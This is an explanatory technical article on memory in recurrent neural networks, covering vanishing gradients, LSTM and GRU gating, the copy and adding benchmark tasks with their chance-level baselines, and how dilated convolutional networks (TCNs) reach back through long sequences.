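# How long recurrent networks retain information: copy tasks and the comparison with convolutional networks

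## Background: recurrent networks, convolutions and the claim of unlimited memory

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and updates a fixed-size vector, its state, at every step. The state is the network's only record of what it has read. Researchers introduced RNNs in the 1980s, and for decades they were the usual choice for sequential data such as speech, handwriting, text and music. One theoretical attraction was that an RNN has no built-in limit on how far back its state can retain information, unlike a network that sees only a fixed stretch of recent input. Researchers have argued since the early 1990s about how much of this advantage remains after training, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines memory.

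### Sequence modelling and the recurrent update

In sequence modelling, a network receives inputs $x_0, \dots, x_T$ and must produce an output $y_t$ for each $x_t$. The output $y_t$ may depend only on $x_0, \dots, x_t$, a rule that Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018) call the causal constraint in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*. The most common case is next-step prediction, where the target is the input shifted by one place. For example, a network may predict each word of a text from the words before it. Translation falls outside this setting because each output word may depend on the whole source sentence.

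A recurrent network obeys the constraint automatically. Its state at step $t$ is

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

and it computes its output from $h_t$. In the plain version the update function is a weighted sum passed through a squashing function:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ are the weights that training adjusts. They are the same at every step, so one network can process sequences of any length. After the update, the network can discard $x_t$.

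However, a plain recurrent network does not protect the information in its state, because it replaces the whole state with newly computed values at each step (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014, *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*). To keep a number for a hundred steps, the network must recompute it at every step through the matrix $U$ and the tanh.

### Backpropagation through time

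Gradient descent trains a network by computing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. For recurrent networks, the standard way to compute these derivatives is backpropagation through time, which unrolls the network into a chain of copies that share the same weights. The result is an ordinary deep network with one layer per time step. A forward pass computes and stores all the states, and a backward pass then carries the error from the end of the chain towards the beginning.

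Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient of the error $E_t$ at step $t$ as a sum over all earlier steps $k$, with $\theta$ standing for the weights:

$$\frac{\partial E_t}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k \le t} \frac{\partial E_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial^+ h_k}{\partial \theta}$$

Each term measures how much the weights' action at step $k$ contributed to the error at step $t$. The last factor is the immediate effect of the weights on $h_k$, with the previous state held fixed. The middle factor transports the error from $t$ back to $k$, and there is only one road for it to travel, since $h_k$ can influence $h_t$ only by way of $h_{k+1}$, then $h_{k+2}$, and so on. So it is a product with one matrix for every step in between:

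$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

A product of many factors tends either to shrink towards zero or to grow very large. In a single unit connected to itself with weight 1, the logistic function, whose slope never exceeds a quarter, reduces the learning signal to at most a quarter of its size at each step. After ten steps, at most $1/4^{10}$ of the signal is left, about a millionth.

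Pascanu and colleagues proposed a fairly simple remedy for exploding gradients, which is to scale the gradient down when its overall size passes a threshold. Vanishing gradients are harder to deal with. The gradient is a sum in which the terms from the distant past are tiny beside those from the last few steps, though the total need not be small. A larger learning rate does not help, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) observe in *Long Short-Term Memory*, because it multiplies both kinds of term alike. Practitioners often also cut the backward pass off after $\tau$ steps to save computation and avoid exploding gradients, but the network then cannot learn correlations longer than $\tau$ (*Machine learning with neural networks*, 2019).

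### The diagnosis of the 1990s

Hochreiter analysed the decaying error signal in his 1991 thesis. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) arrived at a similar analysis in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*. They also ran an experiment that is still useful because it separates whether a network can store information from whether it can learn to do so.

"Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult" (1994) requires that a system store information for an arbitrary time, resist irrelevant fluctuations in its input, and be trainable in reasonable time. Its test case is a single tanh neuron connected to itself. The first few inputs determine which of two classes a sequence belongs to, and the rest are random noise. The neuron has to give its answer at the end, so it must hold one bit, which it can do as the sign of its activation. If the self-connection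 is stronger than 1, the neuron has two stable resting values, one positive and one negative. Inputs below a certain size cannot push it from one to the other, however long they go on, so it can keep the bit indefinitely.

Bengio and colleagues then used gradient descent to find the early input values that would push the neuron to the correct side. They started the self-connection at 1.25, already strong enough to hold the bit. Training succeeded less often as they lengthened the sequence, and almost never for long sequences. Their mathematical analysis explains why. To hold information safely against noise, the state has to sit in a region where each update pulls nearby states together. In such a region, the derivative of the current state with respect to an early one shrinks exponentially as the time between them grows, so the learning signal from the end of the sequence hardly reaches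 the beginning.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber later reported that picking weights at random until the network worked solved many of that period's test problems faster than the proposed algorithms. They reasonably concluded that the problems were very easy. The result also means that good weights were common enough to find by chance, even on problems that had been hard to solve with gradient methods.

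### Gated networks: the LSTM and the GRU

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, so that the error could pass back through many steps without changing. For this to happen in a single self-connected unit, the slope of its activation function times the weight of its self-connection must equal 1 at every step. The unit must therefore be linear and, in the simplest form, have a self-connection weight of exactly 1. A number placed in such a unit stays there until something is added to it. They called this arrangement the constant error carousel.

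On its own, the carousel does not learn well. The same incoming weight has to let a useful input in and keep later inputs out, and the same outgoing weight has to pass the stored value on when it is needed and keep it from disturbing the rest of the network at other times. The LSTM therefore adds gates, which are units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the signals entering and leaving the carousel. With these gates, the LSTM learned artificial tasks that required bridging gaps of more than 1,000 steps, even with noisy input in between.

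The version now in general use has a state made of two vectors, the cell $c_t$ and the output $h_t$:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ (distinct from the update function $f$) multiplies the old cell values, keeping them when it is near 1 and erasing them when it is near 0. The vector $\tilde{c}_t$ holds candidate new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell shows in $h_t$, which is passed to the next layer and to all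 three gates at the following step. In practice $c_t$ changes more slowly than $h_t$.

The 1997 design had no forget gate, which amounts to fixing $f_t$ at 1. Other researchers added one soon afterwards so that the network could clear its own state during long continuous input. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each differing in a single component, over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better, and the forget gate was one of the two most critical components. But the gate also weakens memory, since any value below 1 shrinks the stored number at each step.

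The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a leaner relative from 2014. It has no separate cell and no output gate, and it ties keeping and writing together:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The update gate $z_t$ in a GRU sets how much weight a unit gives its old value, and the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ gets the remaining weight. The candidate is a plain recurrent update, $\tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$, in which a reset gate $r_t$ can blank out the old state. Unlike an LSTM, a GRU therefore cannot keep all of an old value and still add something new.

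The LSTM and the GRU both carry old content forward by addition, and Chung and colleagues argue that this lets the gradient bypass the squashing functions as long as the gates are nearly open. In their comparison on raw speech, with sequences of 8,000 samples and networks of about 169,000 parameters, the test loss was 7.62 for the plain network, 1.26 for the LSTM and 0.88 for the GRU. On music, the three networks had similar losses.

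### The rival with a fixed window

A causal convolution computes each output from the current element and a few earlier ones in the layer below, using the same small filter at every position. The output of a stack of these layers depends on a fixed number of past steps, called its window, whose length is set by the number of layers, the filter size and the spacing between the elements each filter reads. During training, the error passes down through the layers instead of back along the sequence, so it may have to cross only a dozen or so layers to reach an input a thousand steps earlier. Bai and colleagues call their version a temporal convolutional network, or TCN. At run time, a TCN has to store the raw inputs across its whole window, whereas a recurrent network needs only its state.

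### Four readings of "unlimited memory"

Bai and colleagues describe unlimited memory as a theoretical advantage of recurrent networks but conclude from their experiments that this advantage is largely absent in practice. Both statements can be true because "unlimited memory" can refer to at least four different claims.

The weakest version of the claim concerns only the architecture, and says that nothing in the formula $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ cuts off the past. This is correct, and it distinguishes recurrent networks from networks with a finite window. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, use this distinction when they define a model as feed-forward if its prediction at step $t$ depends only on the last $k$ inputs for some finite $k$. But the formula allows a long memory without guaranteeing one. If the matrix $U$ in the plain network is zero, the network forgets everything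 at every step, even though it is still formally recurrent.

A stronger claim is that some setting of the weights keeps the information for any length of time. Bengio's neuron can do this for one bit, and the original LSTM cell, which has a self-connection of 1, can do it for a stored number when its input gate is shut. These are existence proofs, which are fairly easy to construct.

Training may not find such a setting, and a claim that it does or doesn't means little without specifying the optimiser, the starting weights and the number of attempts. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran an automated search over training settings, in some cases for thousands of complete training runs. With a single layer, even plain recurrent networks eventually learned two hard tasks, counting parentheses and adding integers written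 out as text, but they needed a much longer search than the gated networks. A researcher who stopped after fifty runs might have reported that plain networks could not learn these tasks.

The last claim, and the one most practitioners care about, is that a network trained on real data uses information from the distant past. This can be false even when the other three claims are true. If the last few words of a text predict the next one nearly as well as the last thousand do, a long memory would barely improve the network's predictions, so training may not produce one. Miller and Hardt point out that when a network that provably cannot remember for long performs as well as one that in principle could, either the task does not need long-term memory or the second network does not have it.

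### How long and how much

All four can at most mean that memory is unlimited in delay, the time a network holds information. Its capacity, the amount of information it holds, is limited because its state has a fixed size. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio, 2016) restates a point from the 1994 analysis that the smaller the state, the more a network must throw away when it squeezes a long sequence into it.

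Collins and colleagues measured capacity directly by testing whether networks could reproduce a random vector of 64 numbers some steps after receiving it. Networks with fewer than 64 units per layer made errors, while those with more reproduced it almost perfectly, regardless of the type of network. This is roughly one real number per unit. Gated networks are therefore at a disadvantage when compared with plain networks that have the same number of parameters, because gates use parameters that could otherwise provide more units. In Chung's music experiments, about 20,000 parameters allowed for 100 plain units but only 46 GRU units or 36 LSTM units. However, Collins and colleagues found no sign that this kind of capacity limited performance on ordinary tasks such as predicting text.

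In a copy task, a network reads a few random symbols, waits, and must then output them in order. The delay varies, but the amount of information stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues used ten symbols drawn from eight possibilities, which makes 30 bits whether the wait lasts a hundred steps or a thousand. By Collins's estimate, a few dozen units should have ample room for that. Success at a given delay shows that suitable weights exist and that training found them, while failure shows only that training did not find any. The task therefore cannot test the architectural claim of unlimited memory, which is true by inspection. Its results also reveal little about performance on real data, because the task requires only remembering random symbols through a long silence, unlike tasks involving text or music.

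## The copy task: design, chance level and scoring

Most researchers use the version of the copy task that Arjovsky and colleagues set down in 2016. It has ten possible characters: eight symbols that carry content, a blank, and a delimiter that marks the moment to start answering. With the letters A to H as the content symbols, a dash for the blank and a colon for the delimiter, one example with a delay of $T = 10$ looks like this:

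```
input    CAHHBEAGDC---------:----------
target   --------------------CAHHBEAGDC
```

The input consists of the ten symbols, $T-1$ blanks, the delimiter and ten more blanks, for a total of $T+20$ steps. The target has the same length, with $T+10$ blanks followed by the ten symbols. The network therefore has to carry every symbol for $T+10$ steps. In the example, C arrives at step 1 and is due at step 21, and A arrives at step 2 and is due at step 22. Since the last symbol arrives long before the first is due, a recurrent network must hold all ten in its state in between.

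The string holds 30 bits, three for each symbol, so there are more than a billion possible strings ($8^{10}$), too many for a small network to memorize.

### The memoryless baseline

At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible character. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which at a single step is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct character. This loss is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1. Training minimises the average loss over all $T+20$ steps.

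Suppose a guesser knows the layout of the task but remembers none of the symbols. At the first $T+10$ steps it outputs a blank with certainty, which costs nothing. At each of the last ten it can do no better than give all eight symbols a probability of 1/8, because the symbols are independent and equally likely. Each of these steps costs $-\ln(1/8) = \ln 8$, or about 2.08, so the average is

$$\frac{(T+10)\cdot 0 + 10\ln 8}{T+20} = \frac{10 \ln 8}{T+20}$$

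Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019), in *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks*, give the general baseline as $S\ln K/(T+2S)$ for $S$ symbols drawn from an alphabet of $K$.

Arjovsky and colleagues call this the memoryless strategy, which is slightly inaccurate because the strategy requires some memory. The input after the delimiter is blank, as it was during the wait, so the guesser must remember for ten steps that the delimiter has passed. A predictor that saw only the current character could not distinguish the wait from the answer period, and its best possible loss at $T = 1000$ would be about 0.075, nearly four times the baseline. A network that reaches the baseline has therefore learned when to answer, even though it has kept none of the symbols it was meant to copy.

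A loss curve that goes flat at the baseline therefore indicates that the network has recalled nothing, since any reliable recall would lower the loss. A network that remembered one symbol perfectly and guessed the other nine would have a loss of $9\ln 8/(T+20)$, a tenth below the baseline. The number of bits recovered is roughly the gap between the baseline and the measured loss, multiplied by $T+20$ and divided by $\ln 2$. At $T = 1000$, where the baseline is 0.0204, Bai and colleagues report a loss of 0.0204 for their LSTM and 0.0197 for their GRU, so the GRU had recovered about one bit of the thirty.

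A network on a plateau may improve with longer training. Arjovsky and colleagues mention earlier experiments on a related test, the adding problem described below, in which plain recurrent networks started learning only after more than a million training iterations.

### Why accuracy on the last ten symbols is clearer

The baseline falls as the delay grows because more blank steps enter the average. Recall can be equally absent at every delay while the loss gets smaller and smaller:

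| Delay $T$ | Steps in the sequence | Loss with no symbols recalled | Loss with one of ten recalled | Share of all steps correct if the network outputs only blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 520 | 0.0400 | 0.0360 | 98.1% |
| 1000 | 1020 | 0.0204 | 0.0183 | 99.0% |
| 2000 | 2020 | 0.0103 | 0.0093 | 99.5% |

The same loss can therefore mean different things at different values of $T$. A loss of 0.02 is complete failure at $T = 1000$, but at $T = 100$, where the baseline is 0.173, it means that the network has recovered almost nine tenths of the information. Accuracy over the whole sequence is even more misleading, because a network that outputs only blanks is right about 99% of the time, as the last column shows.

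Accuracy on the last ten steps alone is a clearer measure, because chance is then one in eight, or 12.5%, at every delay. Bai and colleagues use it to compare how long different networks retain information, and they report the delay at which accuracy drops below 20%. This threshold is very low, since a network that recalled one symbol and guessed the other nine would score about 21%. Ziv (2019), in *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks*, counts a network as successful only if it reproduces more than 99% of the characters. If errors are independent, a network with 99% accuracy per symbol gets a string of ten entirely right only about 90% of the time.

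Loss is still useful because it can improve when the network gives the right symbol more probability without yet ranking it first, whereas accuracy depends only on the network's top choice. Computing the loss over just the recall steps keeps this advantage and avoids the dilution. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) does this for strings of five symbols drawn from sixteen, so the chance level is $\ln 16$, about 2.77, however long the delay.

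### From one remembered symbol to ten

Authors commonly trace the copy task to the 1997 LSTM paper, although Hochreiter and Schmidhuber never tested whether a network could reproduce a string. In their closest tests, the network had to remember one symbol, which was always one of two. They did establish the principle, which the copy task follows, that every training sequence must have a long gap between the relevant input and the answer. Some earlier algorithms had learned from very short sequences and then generalised to very long ones, so success at a long gap did not prove that they could learn across one.

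In the simplest of these tests, the network received two sequences that differed only in their first and last characters. It had to predict each next character, and it could get the last one right only by retaining the first. With a gap of 100 steps, backpropagation through time on a plain network failed in all 18 trials, each with 5 million training sequences. The LSTM succeeded in every trial, after about 5,000 sequences on average. A second version replaced the fixed characters in the middle with random ones.

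The hardest version added a trigger. The network read an x or a y near the start, then a long run of random distractors, and had to name the early symbol once the trigger appeared. After a minimum number of distractors, each further character had a one-in-ten chance of being the trigger, so the network could not simply count steps. The LSTM bridged more than 1,000 steps on this test, but its state had to keep only one bit, which matters when comparing this result with those on the 30-bit copy task.

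Martens and Sutskever (2011), in *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, used a test much closer to the present design, which they called noiseless memorization. The network read five random bits, then $T$ steps of input that was constant apart from a trigger, and had to output the bits in order. A harder variant used ten symbols drawn from an alphabet of five, or about 23 bits. Arjovsky and colleagues then enlarged the alphabet to eight symbols. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, still use the layout and baseline of Arjovsky and colleagues, with delays of 100 and 250 steps.

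The copy task varies slightly between papers. Bai and colleagues write the blank as 0 and fill the last eleven input steps with the digit 9, so the input marks the whole answering period and the network no longer needs to remember that the delimiter has passed. In *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), the start marker arrives one step later than usual, so the first symbol is due on the same step as the marker. The network must still hold every symbol for the delay plus ten steps, and neither change affects the baseline. Changing the size of the alphabet does affect it. *Geometric Optimisation on Manifolds with Applications to Deep Learning* (Lezcano-Casado, 2022) uses nine content symbols, which raises the baseline at $T = 1000$ from 0.0204 to 0.0215. Under the usual formula, a network performing at chance on this version would appear slightly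 worse than chance.

### What a designer can vary

Delay tests how long a network can retain information, string length tests how much it can retain, and Ziv varied the two separately. In one experiment he fixed the content at 30 symbols from an alphabet of 32, or 150 bits, and trained networks at delays of up to 1,500 steps. In the other he set the delay to zero and lengthened the string from 30 symbols to up to 200. The standard task has 30 bits of content and mostly tests how long networks retain information.

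The delay can be fixed or vary between examples. When it is fixed, each symbol is due exactly $T+10$ steps after it arrived, and a recurrent network can be built to exploit that timing. In *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks*, Henaff, Szlam and LeCun (2016) worked out by hand the weights of a recurrent network that solves this version. They therefore also considered a variant with the delimiter at a random position, for which they knew of no such solution in an ordinary recurrent network whose size stays bounded as $T$ grows.

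The delay can be filled with blanks or random distractors. Blanks are easier because the network has to learn to ignore only one character. With random distractors, it must protect its state against many different inputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that training time depended on the variety of distractors as well as the length of the delay. With a minimum gap of about 1,000 steps, their LSTM needed 49,000 training sequences with 1,000 different distractors and 203,000 with only 50. They attributed the slowdown to the weights oscillating when the same few distractors kept recurring. *CogScale* (2026), a benchmark for sequence models, has both a simple copy test with a silent delay and a selective one, in which the model must reproduce only the marked symbols in a longer sequence.

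The delays used in testing may match those used in training or exceed them. Ziv retrained each network from scratch for every delay and tested it at the same delay. The points on a graph of accuracy against delay then come from separately trained networks, so the graph shows how long a gap networks can be trained to bridge, not how one network gradually forgets. Testing at longer delays than those used in training shows whether the learned rule still works, and a network could do well on one test and badly on the other.

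### The adding problem

The usual companion to the copy task is the adding problem, also from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. In the version that Arjovsky and colleagues use, each step of the input has two parts, a random number between 0 and 1 and a marker that is either 0 or 1. The marker is 1 at exactly two steps, one in each half of the sequence. At the end, the network must output the sum of the two marked numbers. Always answering 1, which is the average sum, gives a mean squared error of $1/12 + 1/12 \approx 0.167$, the variance of the sum. (Bai and colleagues give 0.1767, which looks like a slip.)

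Adding demands much less exact storage than copying. Henaff and colleagues write out a solution that needs a single state value, with $x_t$ the number and $m_t$ the marker:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \max(0,\; x_t + m_t - 1)$$

The second term adds the number to the total when the marker is 1 and leaves the total unchanged when the marker is 0. The network doesn't have to store the two numbers separately or remember which came first, and a small error in the total matters little. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber accepted answers within 0.04 on a sum scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which allows only about a dozen distinguishable answers, or fewer than four bits. In the copy task, by contrast, the network has to reproduce ten symbols in the right order.

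The solution above is also nearly what an LSTM cell does when its forget gate is open. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledged that their design might favour a task that amounts to keeping a running total, so they added a version in which the network had to multiply the marked numbers. Their LSTM learned that too, at a minimum sequence length of 100.

Martens and Sutskever point out that adding is harder than copying in one respect, because an irrelevant number arrives at almost every step and the network has to keep it out of its state while still storing the two marked numbers. A network can also succeed partially. If it stored one marked number exactly and assumed 0.5 for the other, its error would be $1/12$, half the baseline. Arjovsky and colleagues saw something close to this in an LSTM at $T = 750$, whose output had a correlation of 0.991 with the first marked number alone.

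## Dilated causal convolutions: how far back they reach

Bai and colleagues built their TCN from previously tried parts and kept it simple so that it could represent convolutional networks in general. A TCN can copy a symbol only if its window reaches back far enough to include it. A short calculation gives the window's length, but the network may still not learn to use an input inside it.

### Causal convolutions and padding

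A causal convolution with a filter of size $k$ multiplies the current input and the $k-1$ before it by the filter's $k$ weights and adds up the products. Near the start of a sequence, where there are fewer than $k-1$ earlier inputs, the layer fills the gap with zeros, which also makes its output as long as its input. Bai and colleagues say that, apart from this padding, the design is essentially the time-delay neural network that Waibel and others proposed for speech in 1989.

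Each plain causal layer with filter size $k$ extends the window by only $k-1$ steps. In the copy task with $T = 1000$, the network must output each symbol 1,010 steps after it arrives, so a plain stack with filters of size 8 would need 145 layers to reach back that far.

### Dilation

A dilated convolution spaces out the inputs that the filter reads. For a filter $f$ with weights $f(0), \dots, f(k-1)$ and a dilation of $d$, the output at step $s$ is

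$$F(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} f(i)\, x_{s - d\cdot i}$$

A dilated causal convolution with dilation $d = 1$ is an ordinary causal convolution. With filter size $k = 3$ and $d = 4$, the filter uses the current input and the inputs 4 and 8 steps earlier. In general, a layer reaches back $(k-1)d$ steps and needs that many zeros as padding, but still has only $k$ weights per filter.

A single dilated layer skips most of its inputs, so the layers around it have to cover the ones it misses. Bai's team did this by doubling the dilation at each level, to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, following the WaveNet audio generator of 2016. In the simplest case, with filters of size 2 and one convolution per level, a signal at each level either stays at its time step or moves forward by the dilation $d$. Every whole number from 0 to $2^n - 1$ is a sum of distinct powers of two in exactly one way, so $n$ layers connect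 each of the last $2^n$ inputs to the output by exactly one route. Ten layers therefore cover 1,024 steps.

### The residual block

In the TCN, each level is a residual block with two dilated causal convolutions that have the same dilation. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, follows each convolution. The block also rescales its filters (weight normalisation) and, during training, randomly switches off whole channels, the parallel streams of numbers that a layer produces. Finally it adds its own input $x$ to the result $G(x)$ of all this:

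$$o = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + G(x))$$

If $x$ and $G(x)$ have different numbers of channels, a convolution with a filter of size 1 converts $x$ first.

The addition gives the input a shortcut around the block's convolutions, so the block only has to learn a change to its input. If $G(x)$ is close to zero, the block passes its input up almost unchanged. Bai and colleagues removed this shortcut in controlled experiments on three tasks: copying, classifying images of handwritten digits from their pixels in a scrambled order (permuted MNIST), and predicting words in newspaper text (the Penn Treebank). On all three, the networks with shortcuts trained faster and more stably and ended with better results, especially in word prediction.

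### The window formula

A convolution with filter size $k$ and dilation $d$ adds $(k-1)d$ steps to the window, so a block with two of them adds $2(k-1)d$. Over $n$ blocks the dilations are $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{n-1}$, which add up to $2^n - 1$. Counting the current step as well, the window is

$$R = 1 + 2(k-1)(2^n - 1)$$

For a copy task with delay $T$, the window must cover at least $T + 11$ steps: the current one and the $T+10$ before it. The settings that Bai's team published for the copy task exceed this by a wide margin:

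| Delay $T$ | Filter size $k$ | Blocks $n$ | Window in steps | Window needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 9 | 5,111 | 511 |
| 1000 | 8 | 8 | 3,571 | 1,011 |
| 2000 | 8 | 9 | 7,155 | 2,011 |

All three networks have ten channels per layer. One more block of that width, with filters of size 8, roughly doubles the window and adds only about 1,600 weights.

Bai and colleagues describe a sufficiently long window as the most important factor in choosing these settings, and they chose it separately for each task. By the same formula, the window was 61 words in their network for predicting words in the Penn Treebank and 13 steps in their network for the JSB Chorales, a collection of Bach's four-part harmonisations. Neither network can use inputs from before its window.

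*TCNCA* (2023), which combines a TCN with an attention mechanism, generalises the formula to $B$ convolutions per block and a dilation that grows by a factor $f$ from one of $D$ blocks to the next:

$$R = 1 + B(k-1)\,\frac{f^D - 1}{f - 1}$$

With $B = 2$ and $f = 2$ this is the TCN's window. Its designers used $B = 1$ because it gives the longest window for a given number of convolutions. Sixteen convolutions with filters of size 8 reach 3,571 steps if the dilation doubles after every two convolutions, but 458,746 steps if it doubles after every one.

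The length of a TCN's window relative to its input varies widely in practice. *Neural network time-series classifiers for gravitational-wave searches in single-detector periods* (2023) describes a TCN with filters of size 16 and a window of about 1,900 steps, and gives the rule that training works when the window is much longer than the input. *MambaPD* (2026), a study on detecting Parkinson's disease from recordings of brain activity, used a baseline TCN with a window of 253 steps on recordings of 1,024. Each unit covered less than a quarter of a recording, so the network averaged over time before classifying.

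### Why copying is easy for a TCN

Once the window is long enough, a symbol can reach its place in the answer by a short route. In the network for $T = 1000$, the signal has to cover 1,010 steps, and it can do so in three jumps:

$$1010 = 1 \times 2 + 7 \times 16 + 7 \times 128$$

The blocks with dilations of 2, 16 and 128 each move the symbol forward once. The symbol skips the other five blocks through their shortcuts, so it crosses only six convolutions. The longest path through this network crosses sixteen, whereas an LSTM has to carry the same symbol through more than a thousand updates.

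Error signals travel the same routes in reverse during training. If a signal lost a tenth of its size at every convolution or update, it would keep about 19% of its original size after sixteen of them and about $10^{-46}$ of it after 1,010. As the delay grows, the route in a TCN lengthens by only one block for each doubling of the window.

The convolutional network also keeps each symbol at its own time step in every layer, whereas a recurrent network must fit all 30 bits into one vector. Each output requires only the symbol from 1,010 steps earlier, which is three bits, so ten channels are enough.

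A network can solve the whole task by outputting whatever arrived $T+10$ steps ago. Before step $T+11$ there is only padding at that distance, which looks the same as a blank because Bai and colleagues write the blank as 0. A network that followed this rule could ignore the delimiter, but it would give the wrong answer at any other delay because it would have learned a fixed distance rather than how to find the symbols. Trained TCNs may not work this way, but the rule shows how little the standard task requires of a network that can access the right input directly.

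Part of this success comes from the designer, who must know the approximate delay in order to give the TCN a long enough window.

### Reaching an input and using it

Bai and colleagues also varied the filter size while keeping the depth and the total number of weights fixed. On the copy task, networks with larger filters learned faster and better, and those with filters of size 3 or less did no better than random guessing. Large filters also worked better on permuted MNIST. On the Penn Treebank, filters of size 3 worked best, which the team attributes to small filters concentrating on nearby words, the ones that matter most in predicting the next word.

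The copy result is hard to interpret because the description of the experiment gives neither the depth of the networks nor the delay. If the experiment used the published settings for $T = 1000$, with eight blocks, then networks with filters of size 2 had a window of 511 steps, about half of the 1,011 needed, and were certain to fail. Filters of size 3 would have given a window of 1,021 steps, which is just enough. With nine blocks and $T = 500$, even filters of size 2 have a window of 1,023 steps, twice what the task requires, so failure would mean that the networks had not learned to use inputs well within their window.

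When filters of size 3 only just reach far enough back, counting routes suggests why training might still fail. Leaving the shortcuts aside, a route from an input to the output picks one of three weights at each of sixteen convolutions, which makes $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, routes. They cover 1,021 distances (0 to 1,020 steps), an average of about 42,000 routes each, but the distance of 1,010 steps has only 56. All 56 must take the longest possible jump at each of the eight convolutions with a dilation of 16 or more, because a shorter jump at any of them would lose at least 16 steps and there are only ten to spare. The shortcuts of those four blocks would also lose too many steps. Training would therefore have to get a chain of particular weights right before any symbol came through.

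A network can sometimes learn to copy across a distance that has only a small share of its routes. The published network for $T = 500$ learned to copy across 510 steps, although that distance has only about a fiftieth of the routes that an equal split would give it. That is still hundreds of millions of routes. Bai and colleagues say that TCNs are fairly insensitive to their settings as long as the window is sufficient, which probably has to mean longer than the strict minimum.

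A separate experiment shows that a network with a long window can still copy poorly. Many earlier convolutional networks for text used gated activations, in which the output of one convolution, passed through the logistic function, gates the output of another. Bai's team added such gates to their TCN, keeping the number of weights about the same. At $T = 1000$, the loss on the copy task rose from 0.000035 to 0.00508. The memoryless baseline is 0.0204, so the plain network recovered nearly all of the 30 bits and the gated one between 22 and 23. The gated network still did better than the recurrent networks.

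Gating roughly doubles the number of convolutions, so the gated network must have had fewer channels to keep the number of weights equal. The gates also multiply the signal by a number below 1 at every convolution, much as a forget gate does at every time step. Either could explain the worse result, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Gating made little difference on the other tasks. It slightly improved word and character prediction on the Penn Treebank and slightly worsened prediction on text8, a sample of Wikipedia text.

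### How a convolution weighs the inputs in its window

Researchers in computer vision had already found that the inputs in a window do not count equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much an output changes when one input changes slightly. They call the region where this effect is not negligible the effective receptive field. (The name invites confusion, because Bai's team uses "effective history" for the whole window.)

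Their argument is the same kind of route counting, applied to ordinary convolutions. Inputs in the middle of the window reach the output by many routes, and those at the edges by very few. In a stack of $n$ undilated layers with filters of size 2 and all weights equal to 1, the influence of the input at position $t$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$, the number of ways to take $t$ jumps in $n$ layers. For large $n$ these coefficients form a bell curve. With random weights, the variance of the influence has the same shape. For filters of size $k$, the standard deviation of the curve is

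$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The window grows in proportion to $n$ but the width of the bell curve only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so in deeper networks most of the influence comes from a smaller fraction of the window. With filters of size 3, twenty layers have a window of 41 inputs and a standard deviation of about 3.7, so about 95% of the influence comes from the central 15 inputs. Eighty layers have a window of 161 inputs, and the same share comes from about the central 29.

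In computer simulations, Luo and colleagues found growth close to these predictions. They also measured two image networks before and after training. One, which labelled each part of a street scene, had a window 505 pixels wide, but the region that mattered was about 100 pixels wide before training and nearly 150 afterwards. The other, an image classifier, had a window of 74 by 74 pixels, larger than its 32-by-32 images, but even after training the region that mattered did not fill the image.

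Similar patterns appear in audio networks. *Receptive Field Regularization Techniques for Audio Classification and Tagging* (2021) measures the influential region of the input by sending a gradient signal back from a late layer. *ECAPA2* (2024) reports bell-shaped influence in two kinds of speaker-recognition network.

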